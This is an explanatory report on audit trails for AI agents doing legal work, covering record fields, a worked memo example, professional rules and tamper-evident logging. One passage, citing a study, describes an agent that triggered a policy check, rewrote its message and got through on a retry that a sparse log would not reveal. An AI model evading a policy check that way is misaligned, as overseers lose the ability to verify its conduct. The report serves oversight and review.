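# Audit trails for AI-generated legal work and whether reviewers can inspect long reasoning records

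## What is an audit trail of AI legal work, and what is in a twelve-step record?

An audit trail is a chronological record from which someone can work out what happened in a computer system and who was responsible. The idea comes from computer security and is older than generative AI. In one definition from *audit trail*, a glossary entry by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the record must let a reader reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from its beginning to its results.

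In legal practice the term now also covers the record an AI system leaves when it researches a question or drafts a document, and the record of what lawyers then did with the result. Lawyers have a fairly new reason to care about these records, because systems now entering practice take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. Meyers and Adler observe in *Who supervises the system?* (2026) that for two years the profession's discussion of AI centred on a lawyer who asks a system a question and checks the answer. With the newer systems, they write, the lawyer supervises "a system of delegated decisions".

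Often nobody watches those decisions as they happen, so the supervising lawyer has to rely on the record, which the makers of legal AI offer for that purpose. Whether a lawyer with an hour to spare can find a mistake in the record depends first on what it contains.

### What an agent does with a legal task

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as search, without a new instruction for each step. In *2026: The Year of Agents in Legal AI*, a post for the legal AI company Legora, Parlow and Wilson distinguish agents from two older kinds of product: chatbots, which answer questions, and chained workflows, which run a sequence of prompts written in advance. An agent makes a plan, then repeats a loop of reasoning, action and evaluation until the task is complete, so nobody has to define every step beforehand.

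In August 2026, the legal publisher LexisNexis changed its AI assistant, Lexis+ with Protégé, from a fixed workflow to a looping one. According to LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils Legal Intelligence Engine, Rebuilding Protégé Around Dynamic Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the earlier version followed predefined steps to create a brief. The new one picks models, tools and sources to suit the request, and it can check its output and redo work that falls short.

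*Long Horizon Agents*, a help page from Harvey, another legal AI company, shows how this works in practice. The user describes a whole objective, such as reviewing every contract in a data room, extracting the key terms and drafting a summary memo in the firm's template. The user can ask for a plan to approve or edit, or let the agent start immediately. The agent searches the firm's document system for relevant material. If something is ambiguous, it pauses to ask the user a question. If the user skips the question, the agent proceeds on its best guess. The user can close the program while the agent works and come back to finished files.

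A firm can examine a fixed workflow once, before anyone uses it, and know the sequence that every later run will follow. An agent's sequence may differ each time, so the firm can learn what it was only from the record of that run.

The finished document shows little of that sequence. Dennis Kennedy, who writes on legal technology, gives the example of a contract request that passes through an AI intake system. The system classifies the request, pulls a template, suggests fallback language, generates a draft and routes it for review, and the agreement goes out with the wrong cap on liability. Kennedy asks, "The draft looked fine, but how did it get that way?" The retrieval step may have ignored the latest policy, or a tagging error may have sent the draft around a human check, but the cause can't be determined from the draft alone.

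### Event log, stated reasoning and audit trail

Everything that an agent run leaves behind for a reader is the record, and it has two parts.

The software around the model writes the event log, which records the prompts, searches, documents opened, outputs, times and model version. The model writes the stated reasoning, which is its own account of why it took each step. The event log deserves more trust because it doesn't depend on the model's account. If the software logs every file access, the log will show that the agent opened an invoice at 14:02 whether or not the model mentions it. The model's explanation of why the invoice mattered is generated text, like the memo, and may not match what produced the answer. The extent to which stated reasoning does match is called faithfulness.

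An audit trail is the record plus an account of who reviewed, changed and approved what, and when, kept so that someone can examine it later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) similarly defines a trail as linking technical events to human decisions such as approvals and waivers. The paper is mostly about the life of a model, including its training data and release, rather than a single legal memo, but its main criticism readily applies to legal work. Organisations tend to leave approvals in email threads and informal documents, where nobody can match them to the technical events. Ojewale and colleagues want each approval to be a separate entry in the trail.

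### The fields of a full trail

An audit trail for an ordinary computer system should record, at a minimum, when each event occurred, which user it is associated with, which program or command started it and what the result was, according to *Audit Trails*, a chapter of NIST's introductory handbook on computer security. For sensitive applications, the chapter adds "before" and "after" versions of each changed record.

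Ojewale and colleagues propose that each record in an AI audit trail have core fields for the event identifier, time, system, actor, event type, model identifier and details. They also want the trail to include settings that shape the model's behaviour, such as prompt templates and retrieval configuration. For legal work, an article on Conventus Law by the software vendor Lawcadia lists four layers to record: input data, AI outputs, human review actions and workflow decisions. It recommends storing each AI output before anyone edits it. Otherwise a later reader cannot tell the lawyer's words from the AI's.

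These requirements can be compared with a real log, the history that a customer's administrators can export from Harvey. Harvey publishes the log's fields in *Get Query History (v2)*.

| What a full trail holds | What it is for | Fields in Harvey's export |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the instruction and the files supplied | Seeing what the agent had to work with | The query, the client-matter number and, on request, a mark on each file as user-attached or generated |
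| Sources retrieved at each step | Seeing what the agent found and opened | One "source" field, for example "Files" |
| Outputs before editing | Separating the AI's text from the lawyer's | The response, though some event types may show only "NA" |
| Reviewer actions | Seeing who checked, changed and approved the work | User feedback; no approval field |
| Model version and settings | Knowing which system produced the work | No such field |
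| Times | Putting events in order | Time of the event in UTC |

The export also has an open-ended metadata field whose contents vary by event type, so some runs may include more information than the table shows. But the named fields describe a question and its response much better than they describe twelve steps in between.

A record with an entry for every step can still lack the details needed to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, from fidelity, the share of required fields preserved for each action. A log that notes a database call but omits the search terms and results has full coverage of that call but very low fidelity, so nobody can reconstruct the call from it.

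They also point to gaps between the entries. In one of their scenarios, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, triggered a policy check, rewrote the message and obtained a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from the two entries whether the email went through on the first try or on a retry that got around the policy. They find that existing tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases.

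Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when someone tests a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record leaves the matter undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable however many other events the log holds. Suppose a law firm requires a partner's approval before any AI-drafted memo goes to a client. If the log has no approval field, reviewers cannot use it to determine whether the firm followed its rule, even if it holds ten thousand well-kept entries about searches and outputs.

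### A memo in twelve steps

Suppose a company hired a consultancy to survey a building. The consultancy delivered a defective report on 3 March 2020 and continued to send invoices, the last dated 20 November 2020. The company plans to file a claim for breach of contract on 1 June 2026. The law governing the contract allows six years to file, counted in this case from delivery of the defective report. A lawyer asks an agent for a memo on whether the claim is out of time.

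The agent takes these steps:

1. Restate the question.
2. Extract the facts and dates from the client's file.
3. Choose the governing law.
4. Find the limitation rule, which sets the deadline for suing.
5. Search for cases.
6. Select the cases that matter.
7. Extract their holdings, meaning what each court decided.
8. Check their later treatment, in case another court has overruled or doubted them.
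9. Apply the rule to the dates.
10. Test the counterarguments.
11. Draft the memo.
12. Check the citations.

The error is at step 2, where the agent records the claim as arising on the date of the last invoice, 20 November 2020, instead of the date the report was delivered. Six years from delivery ends in early March 2026, so a filing on 1 June is about three months late and the company has lost the claim. The agent's date puts the deadline in November 2026, which makes the same filing appear more than five months early.

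Every later step would be correct if the date were right. The agent picks the right law and rule, cites real cases that are still good law, and does the arithmetic correctly. Here are three entries as a reviewer might see them.

| | Step 2: extract facts and dates | Step 9: apply the rule | Step 12: check citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (18 May 2026) | 14:02 | 14:19 | 14:31 |
| Input | Client file | Working notes from steps 1 to 8 | Draft memo |
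| Documents opened | Contract, delivery email, survey report, five invoices | None | One statute, six cases |
| Output | Claim arose 20 November 2020 (invoice 5) | Period ends 20 November 2026; filing on 1 June 2026 is in time | Seven of seven citations confirmed |
| Stated reasoning | "The final invoice marks the end of the consultancy's work, so I use its date." | "The planned filing falls well before the end of the period." | "Each authority exists and supports the point made." |
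| Model version | Same for all steps | Same for all steps | Same for all steps |

Apart from the stated reasoning, the first five rows of the step 2 entry come from the event log. They include the delivery email, so the agent had the right date, but the entry gives only the email's name. A reviewer has to open the email, or already know that delivery starts the clock, to notice the error. The stated reasoning is short and sounds sensible. By step 9 the mistake has become an ordinary premise, and the input is listed only as "working notes", which doesn't single out the date that the whole answer depends on. Nian and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such traces, which record what each step did but not what it relied on, so the reader has to infer the connection. Step 12 may even make matters worse, because a clean citation check reassures the reviewer without testing the date.

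Real records are likely to be messier than this one. *LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) recorded how law students worked when acting as lawyers for small businesses. The students tagged their actions with the part of the task they belonged to and could note their reasons, while software logged keystrokes and searches. Sessions averaged 101 minutes. The students went back to earlier parts of the task and reordered them as new information came in, whereas the workflows that language models generated were more sequential and seldom backtracked. That difference has probably shrunk since, because products such as Protégé now go back and redo their work. An agent that does so would leave repeated searches and abandoned drafts in the record, so a twelve-step task could easily produce many more than twelve entries.

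### Three jobs for one trail

A firm can use an audit trail to help catch errors before anyone uses the work, to help reconstruct events after something has gone wrong, or to prove that a person reviewed the work. A trail may serve one of these purposes well and another poorly. The NIST chapter makes part of this distinction. Some organisations keep audit trails as a kind of insurance and leave them alone until there is a problem, while others use them to support daily operations. Timing matters a great deal for the second use, and the chapter warns that even the best trail "is of limited value without timely review of the logged data".

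Someone would have had to notice the wrong date before March 2026 to save the claim. The agent in the example runs in May, so catching the error now can only keep the client from spending money on a hopeless filing. The lawyer might carry out a final review, which is one check after the agent has finished. The firm might instead use checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person has checked the work so far. The lawyer could also make a source check, which means opening the cited authority or document and comparing it with what the work says about it. Here, a source check would need to cover the delivery email as well as the cases. Automation bias and approval fatigue can interfere with all of these checks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when evidence against it is available, and approval fatigue is the decline in attention of a person who has to approve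 many things, most of them harmless.

Reconstruction is an easier reading task. Once a court has dismissed the claim as late, the firm knows the fault concerns a date and can trace 20 November 2020 back through the entries to step 2. The event log matters most for this task, preferably kept in storage that reveals tampering. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail establishes the order of events, but an investigator still has to judge what caused what.

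Proof of review depends on the part of the trail that records what people did. The Lawcadia article on Conventus Law names the lack of a clear record of human review as the most frequent gap in legal teams' trails, though it gives no figures and Lawcadia sells software that fills the gap. Suppose the firm in the example does keep such a record, with an entry showing that a named lawyer approved the memo at 16:40. The entry would accurately show the approval, but not whether the lawyer ever looked at the delivery email. The trail could later lead an investigator straight to step 2, but the client would already have relied on a wrong memo, even though the trail had served two of its purposes well.

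### What current products show

The makers' own pages describe fairly similar displays, which show a plan before the work, progress during it and sources afterwards. In LexisNexis' *Legal AI Drafting & Agentic Work*, Protégé proposes a multi-step plan for the user to edit and approve, then shows progress step by step. LawNext adds that the system indicates what data each step draws on and where each piece of a drafted document comes from. Harvey's long-horizon agents have an output panel with a task list, the generated files and the documents the agent referenced. Harvey goes further on its general product page, *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment*, and promises that "every step is logged". Legora promises "complete audit trails", without listing their fields.

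Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, says in *What true deep research looks like* that each research report from its CoCounsel Legal product comes with a log of the questions explored, the sources consulted and how the system formed its conclusions. The company calls this a "detailed audit trail", but in the terms used here it is a record, since the description covers the system's work and not the lawyer's review of it. *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026), written on the company's behalf, describes two more features. A citation ledger tracks every source the AI draws on and confirms that the AI read it. A function called Verify, launched in February 2026, sets each assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages.

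Firms' administrators see a different record. Harvey's *Audit Logs* lists the event types that a customer can retrieve, many of which concern running the software, such as log-ins, permission changes, file uploads and exports. A few record a reviewer's actions, such as applying or dismissing suggested edits in Microsoft Word or marking a review event as completed. These logs would be useful to a security team, but a lawyer who wants to know why a memo gives 20 November 2020 as the starting date would learn more from the task list and sources in the output panel, and most from the client's file.

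## What do professional rules require a lawyer to check?

A lawyer who approves the agent's memo on the survey contract is responsible for the wrong date in it. It is less obvious whether the lawyer had to check only the memo before approving it or also the record of how the agent produced it.

Each US state has its own rules of professional conduct. Most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national organisation. The ABA's ethics committee publishes opinions on how to apply the Model Rules. These opinions are advisory, but state bars often use them as a starting point.

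Lawyers have to check the output and to understand and control the tool. Neither the ABA's opinion on generative AI nor California's 2026 guidance on agents tells them to read an agent's record. They may still need to read parts of it, because some mistakes don't show in the finished work.

### The ABA's standard for checking output

The ABA committee issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024, before most of the agents now sold to law firms existed. Its examples involve tools that summarise documents, suggest ideas or draft text.

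Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which the committee interprets to mean that lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do. They need not become experts and may rely on someone else's expertise. They must also give the output an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review".

The appropriate amount of review depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller subset of the contracts and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read the whole set. The committee doesn't say how large the subset should be or how many errors would be too many.

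This reasoning works best for a task that the tool repeats many times in much the same way. It applies less well to a memo on a limitation period, because even if the agent handled ten earlier memos correctly, that is little evidence that it took the right date from this client's file.

The committee also allows less review for tools designed for legal practice, or for a narrow task such as generating ideas, particularly when the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The objection is that this is too lax, because the fact that a tool was designed for lawyers doesn't show how often it is wrong. Experience is also poor evidence if the lawyer never checked the earlier results closely, since they may have missed errors.

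The committee could reply that unchecked use provides no "reasonable basis" for anything. But the objection seems stronger for agents than for the tools of 2024, because Harvey, Protégé and CoCounsel are made for legal practice, so the allowance for lighter review would cover the systems that do the most work without supervision.

The committee is stricter about court filings. Before submitting material to a court, lawyers must review the output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors. The committee lists misstatements of law and fact, and failure to include controlling authority, among these errors.

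The memo in the example goes to a client, so the more flexible standard applies. Even so, good past experience with the agent would be a weak defence for a lawyer who did not read the delivery email, because the whole answer depends on one date that takes a minute to check.

### Must a lawyer be able to explain how the tool reached its answer?

Some sellers of legal AI describe a stricter duty. *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), which the legal software company Filevine supplied to National Law Review, credits Opinion 512 with the point that a lawyer who cannot explain how a tool reached its output "cannot meaningfully supervise it". The article recommends reasoning logs, which it describes as a step-by-step trail of every action an agent took. If the attribution were correct, a lawyer would have something close to an ethical duty to study the record.

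Opinion 512 contains no such statement. Its section on supervision applies Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which are about people. Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs or retains, including outside services. Both rules require "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the people being supervised act consistently with the lawyer's professional duties, so the Filevine article also overstates the duty to supervise when it calls it "absolute".

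The committee turns these rules into fairly ordinary instructions for running a firm:

- Managers must set clear policies on which uses of generative AI the firm permits.
- Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their professional obligations when they use it.
- Lawyers and staff must receive training, which could cover how the technology works, its limits and the safe handling of data.
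- When a lawyer relies on an outside provider, the committee draws on older opinions about outsourcing and cloud computing. These suggest looking into the provider's reliability and security, and finding out whether it keeps the client's information.

A lawyer could do all of this without being able to explain how the tool arrived at a particular answer. The closest thing to a duty to explain is in the opinion's section on communicating with clients. If a client asks how the lawyer did the work, or whether the lawyer used AI, the lawyer has to answer. This duty covers the lawyer's working methods, so "I used this product and checked its citations" could be enough.

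A rule requiring lawyers to explain how an AI model reached its output before using that output would be nearly impossible to obey. The State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, acknowledges in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even the people who create generative AI products lack clarity about how they work. The guidance goes on to explain how lawyers may use these products.

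The ABA committee asks for independent verification, and a reasoning log may not meet that standard either. A lawyer who accepts the date in the memo because the agent's stated reasoning supports it is checking one piece of the model's text against another. Opening the delivery email would be an independent check.

Filevine has a good argument for looking beyond the output. Suppose an agent prepares documents to hand over to the other side in a lawsuit and leaves out an important one because it misapplied a filter for privileged material. A lawyer could read every document in the set and still miss the mistake. The lawyer also needs to know what the agent excluded, which a good event log would show.

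The same problem arises with the ABA's duty to correct a failure to include controlling authority, because the missing case is not in the draft. A lawyer could look for it among the cases the agent found and rejected, or run a new search. For finding such omissions, a list of what the agent opened and discarded is more useful than an explanation of why its answer is right.

The same grounds support part of the article's practical advice. For a chronology drawn from 10,000 pages of medical records, it recommends that every claim link to the source document and that lawyers refuse to use output without such links. It also recommends that firms save the reasoning log of each high-stakes task in the client's permanent file. These recommendations come from a company, and Opinion 512 does not require them.

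### California's guidance on agents

California has gone further than the ABA in addressing AI agents. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider guidance on their use. A working group of the bar's ethics committee then reviewed the technology and watched live demonstrations (Mohebbi and Brewer, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, 2026). The bar's trustees approved the new guidance in May 2026.

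A lawyer must oversee a system more closely when it has more autonomy. Before relying on an agent, the lawyer must understand how much autonomy it has, when it may act without prompting, what data it can access and which safeguards prevent errors. The lawyer must reassess the system periodically, because updates change it, and again before giving it a new kind of legal task. An event log that recorded the model version would help with these reassessments.

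For a particular piece of work, the State Bar of California focuses on the output. Lawyers must review everything an AI tool produces for a court filing, including the analysis and citations, independently verify it, and correct any errors. Competence also requires the lawyer to keep control of strategy, not just catch invented cases.

The guidance may also require lawyers to check an agent's intermediate steps. It makes them responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings" but doesn't define "decisions". If the word includes choices an agent makes along the way, the lawyer in the example had to approve the use of 20 November 2020 at step 2, either at a checkpoint or by looking at the record. If it means only decisions about the client's case, such as whether to file, a proper review of the memo would be enough.

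The surrounding text partly supports the broader reading. The committee worries that when agents put legal steps in order and prioritise issues, they shape choices that belong to the lawyer. But on the broadest reading, a lawyer would have to approve every search and every discarded case, which would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The committee probably meant something in between, but lawyers have to guess which decisions need their approval.

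The guidance is much clearer about what an agent may send outside the firm. An agent must not file documents or communicate with a court on its own, and a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. A lawyer also must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. A firm could satisfy these requirements with a single final review. The committee warns that agents make it easier to rely on automated processes "without contemporaneous review", but it doesn't require checkpoints between research steps.

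It doesn't mention event logs, reasoning records or audit trails. It calls for "supervisory controls and verification mechanisms" and leaves the choice of mechanism to the lawyer. A firm could choose to keep a detailed record as one of them, but that wouldn't relieve anyone of the duty to review the output.

Under the guidance, California lawyers may bill clients for the time they actually spend reviewing and editing AI output. The committee also suggests that firms consider flat fees, under which the firm bears the cost of any extra time spent on the file.

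### The proposed changes to California's rule comments

The Practical Guidance is a resource for lawyers and not part of the rules. The State Bar's ethics committee has separately been drafting changes to the official comments on six rules. Its drafts have become less demanding about AI output in general.

The first version of California's proposed rule changes, open for comment until 4 May 2026, would have required lawyers to verify any AI output they used in representing a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The committee revised it after reading the public comments. The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of their use of technology,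 including inputs and outputs. The firmer duty to verify would apply to authorities they cite to a court, a client or anyone else.

For court filings, the lawyer would have to ensure that no cited authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Another comment would call on managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI.

Under the June version, the lawyer in the example would have to verify the memo's authorities, all of which are real and still good law. The date would fall under the looser duty of professional judgment. The mention of inputs helps a little because the delivery email was one of them, but the lawyer would have to decide that the email was worth opening.

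Comments on the June version closed on 6 August. The amendments are open for comment again until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. The state Supreme Court would have to adopt any change to the rules.

Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises the committee for a draft that never uses the term "agentic AI", although the court had asked about it. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a comment on all "technology" covers agents. But the June summary doesn't specify whether judgment about "all aspects" of use includes the agent's intermediate choices, and it doesn't mention logs or staged review.

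### Other states' approaches

Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208 covers AI agents that handle client intake, the first contact with people who may want to hire the firm. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that the opinion applies the duty to supervise in Oregon's version of Rule 5.3 to the company providing the service and doesn't treat the agent itself as an "assistant". In a footnote to its guidance, California's committee instead bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on competence.

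The difference affects how a lawyer supervises. A lawyer supervising a provider would naturally ask about its reliability, its contract terms and how the firm has set up the product, while one supervising an assistant would read the assistant's work. Filevine, in a National Law Review article, prefers the second comparison and wants new associates to audit an agent's reasoning as rigorously as they would a junior colleague's memo. But a partner supervising a junior lawyer usually reads the memo and asks about the doubtful parts, and few would ask for notes on every search.

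Client intake is unusual because the conversation log is also the work product. If an agent guarantees a prospective client a particular result, the harm occurs when the person reads the message. To check what the agent promised, a lawyer has to read the log.

Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how long-standing duties apply to generative tools and agents but creates no new obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). An Alabama lawyer would therefore have to inspect a record only if an existing duty, such as competence, required it in that matter.

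Two larger bars have since addressed AI agents specifically. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, includes a guideline for "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", separate from the one on supervising nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems.

In Florida, a proposed advisory opinion would prohibit AI agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. It would also have lawyers tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program, and warn them that their own chat histories with outside AI services may not be privileged. A bar committee is due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026, and Robert reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (2026) that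 a final vote would probably come in the spring. These provisions don't settle how a lawyer should check a twelve-step memo, which an agent could still produce under the proposal.

### What courts treat as inadequate checking

Courts have mostly dealt with cruder errors than the wrong date in the example. Lawyers have filed documents that cite nonexistent cases or quote words no judge wrote.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 even though he had made some attempt to check his briefs. He wrote drafts, used ChatGPT to improve them, and ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors, but he didn't read the final versions before filing them. In his opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court held that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and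 verified".

That is stricter than the wording of the State Bar's guidance, which requires independent verification but doesn't explicitly require the lawyer to personally read each authority. It also means that a final step like step 12 in the example can't replace human reading. Even if the agent's report of "seven of seven citations confirmed" is true, a California lawyer would still have to read all seven authorities before filing.

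The court refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabricated citations. Although they had every reason to look for weaknesses in the brief, they too seem to have missed the fabrications until the court raised the problem.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California from the same year, a lawyer used the legal research tools CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, along with Google Gemini, to outline a brief. He sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who used it in the brief without knowing that AI had produced it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two cited authorities didn't exist. The special master, a private lawyer or former judge whom a court appoints to handle part of a case, ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

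Two of the three tools in *Lacey* were made for lawyers, so critics of the ABA's allowance for such tools can cite the case as an example. It doesn't prove their point, because the errors may have come from Gemini, the third tool. The handoff between the two firms perhaps matters more for agents. The second firm received material that looked like a colleague's research and treated it as already checked, much as step 9 of the example relies on the date from step 2 without checking it.

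Penalties haven't ended such filings. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings. With that many, opening even a few of the authorities would probably have revealed the problem. Mohebbi and Brewer note that in April 2026 California's State Bar publicised three disciplinary matters over AI misuse and fabricated authorities.

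Florida has also added the duty to its procedural rules. A lawyer who signs a pleading there now represents that he or she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

The lawyers in *Noland* and *Lacey* were at fault for not opening the sources, and reading a log of how the AI had worked would not have cured that. The cases are less helpful for an error like the one at step 2, where every authority is real and the mistake is in the facts. Other rules cover facts, including Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules in US federal courts. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to gain it. If the lawyer in the example filed a claim in federal court stating that it arose on 20 November 2020, a judge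 could reasonably ask why nobody had opened the delivery email.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but this seldom affects law firms. High-risk systems include those intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular set of facts. They also include systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A firm's ordinary research and drafting for its own clients falls outside this category.

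Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The purposes include identifying risks and monitoring how the systems operate. The article requires an event log, but it doesn't require the model to write down its reasoning.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

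These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). From then on, a court that used a high-risk agent to research a limitation question would have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but a law firm that used the same agent to advise the client would not have to under these provisions.

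## What is an audit trail good for after the work is done?

A law firm with no legal duty to keep logs still has a good reason to store a full record of every agent run, even if nobody reads most of the records. Storage is cheap, and the firm can't know in advance which memo will contain an error. When one does, the firm needs to find out where the error entered, which other clients it may affect and who approved the work.

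### From the client's complaint back to step 2

Suppose the client in the example trusts the memo and files its claim on 1 June 2026. In February 2027 the court dismisses the claim as late, and the client complains to the firm. An investigator could work backwards through the record:

1. The memo puts the end of the limitation period at 20 November 2026. Step 9 has the same date, so the drafting at step 11 didn't introduce the error.
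2. Step 9 added six years to 20 November 2020. The arithmetic is right, so the fault is in the starting date, which came from the notes of earlier steps.
3. Step 2 is the earliest entry that treats 20 November 2020 as the start of the claim.
4. The same entry lists the delivery email among the documents the agent opened, which rules out a missing document.
5. The email gives the delivery date as 3 March 2020, which puts the real deadline in early March 2026.
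6. The agent's unedited output matches the memo the client received, so no lawyer changed the date. A named lawyer approved the memo at 16:40 on 18 May.

The record helps explain how the wrong date got into the memo, although a lawyer might have found the error faster by comparing the memo with the client's file. If the email had been missing, the firm would look for a failed upload, and if a lawyer had typed the date, it would look at staff training. The record shows that the agent had both dates and used the wrong one, and the agent may have done the same in other matters.

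The firm can now search its logs for other limitation memos in which an agent took the starting date from an invoice. If one of those claims is still in time, the firm can file it before the real deadline. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping records that nobody has read, since a record that came too late to help one client could still save another client's claim. But the firm can search only for what the log contains. Harvey's export has no field for the model version, so a firm that suspected a particular version couldn't filter for it.

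### The record as a defence

In a malpractice case, the client generally has to show that the lawyer's mistake caused the loss. The log's timestamps would help the firm here, since they show that the agent ran after the deadline. The firm would still be responsible for the cost of the filing. And if the client had first asked for advice in January, the same timestamps would show that the firm didn't start the research until after the deadline.

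A disciplinary body may have to decide whether a supervising lawyer made reasonable efforts. Entries that show who reviewed the work, what they opened and what they changed are better evidence of this than a lawyer's memory. But they help only a lawyer who did the checking. A complete record in *Noland* would have shown that other AI systems checked the briefs and that no lawyer read the final versions.

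Law firms' corporate clients may start asking for such records too. On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions and decisions and the system's actions. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct what an agent did across several systems and outside companies.

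Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Prosecutors may give credit to a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. But a company that expects these questions could reasonably ask the same of a law firm whose agents handle its contracts.

### How a log can reveal tampering

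After a complaint, a firm has a motive to make its records look better, so they are more persuasive if the firm can show that nobody has changed them.

The first protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. This stops ordinary users from changing existing entries, but an administrator who controls the storage may still be able to.

The next protection is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from text. A common method, SHA-256, turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

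In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is:

hash(*n*) = H(content of entry *n*, hash(*n* − 1))

Suppose that after the complaint someone changes the date at step 2 to 3 March 2020. The hash of step 2 no longer matches the copy stored in step 3. Correcting that copy changes the hash of step 3, which then no longer matches the copy stored in step 4. To hide the edit, the forger would have to recalculate every later entry, including the lawyer's approval.

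A digital signature makes this harder. The system signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider can't sign the rewritten entries, but an insider who holds the key can.

To catch the insider, the firm regularly sends an outside timestamping service a hash of all its recent entries. The service signs the hash together with the time. If the insider rewrote the log in 2027, the new version would not match the hash the service stamped in May 2026.

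With all of this in place, the firm can prove that the step 2 entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. It can't prove that the entry is true or that anyone read it, so the date of 20 November 2020 would still pass every test.

### The legal AI provenance draft

One detailed design for legal work is Yamakawa's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no formal standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's page lists the company AILEX as the author and shows the draft as an individual submission that expired in September 2026, six months after its last revision. Kamimura's separate draft of the general framework (2026) expires on 22 January 2027.

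The legal draft sets three levels of protection:

| | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain and signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside timestamp | None | Daily | Hourly |
| Text behind the hashes | Not kept | Recoverable for a time | Kept in full, then recoverable for a time |
| Minimum retention of entries | 6 months | 3 years | 10 years |

Bronze would be nearly useless for the investigation above. The firm could have deleted its entries in November 2026, three months before the court dismissed the claim. Even before then, the log would contain only a hash of the step 2 output. The firm could use it to confirm that a copy kept elsewhere was genuine, but nobody could read the date from the hash.

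Silver leaves a gap of up to a day between recording a step and timestamping it. An operator with the signing key could rewrite step 2 at 17:00 on 18 May, before that day's hash went to the timestamping service, and the timestamp would then confirm the false version. Yamakawa acknowledges that an authorised operator could forge or suppress entries in this way.

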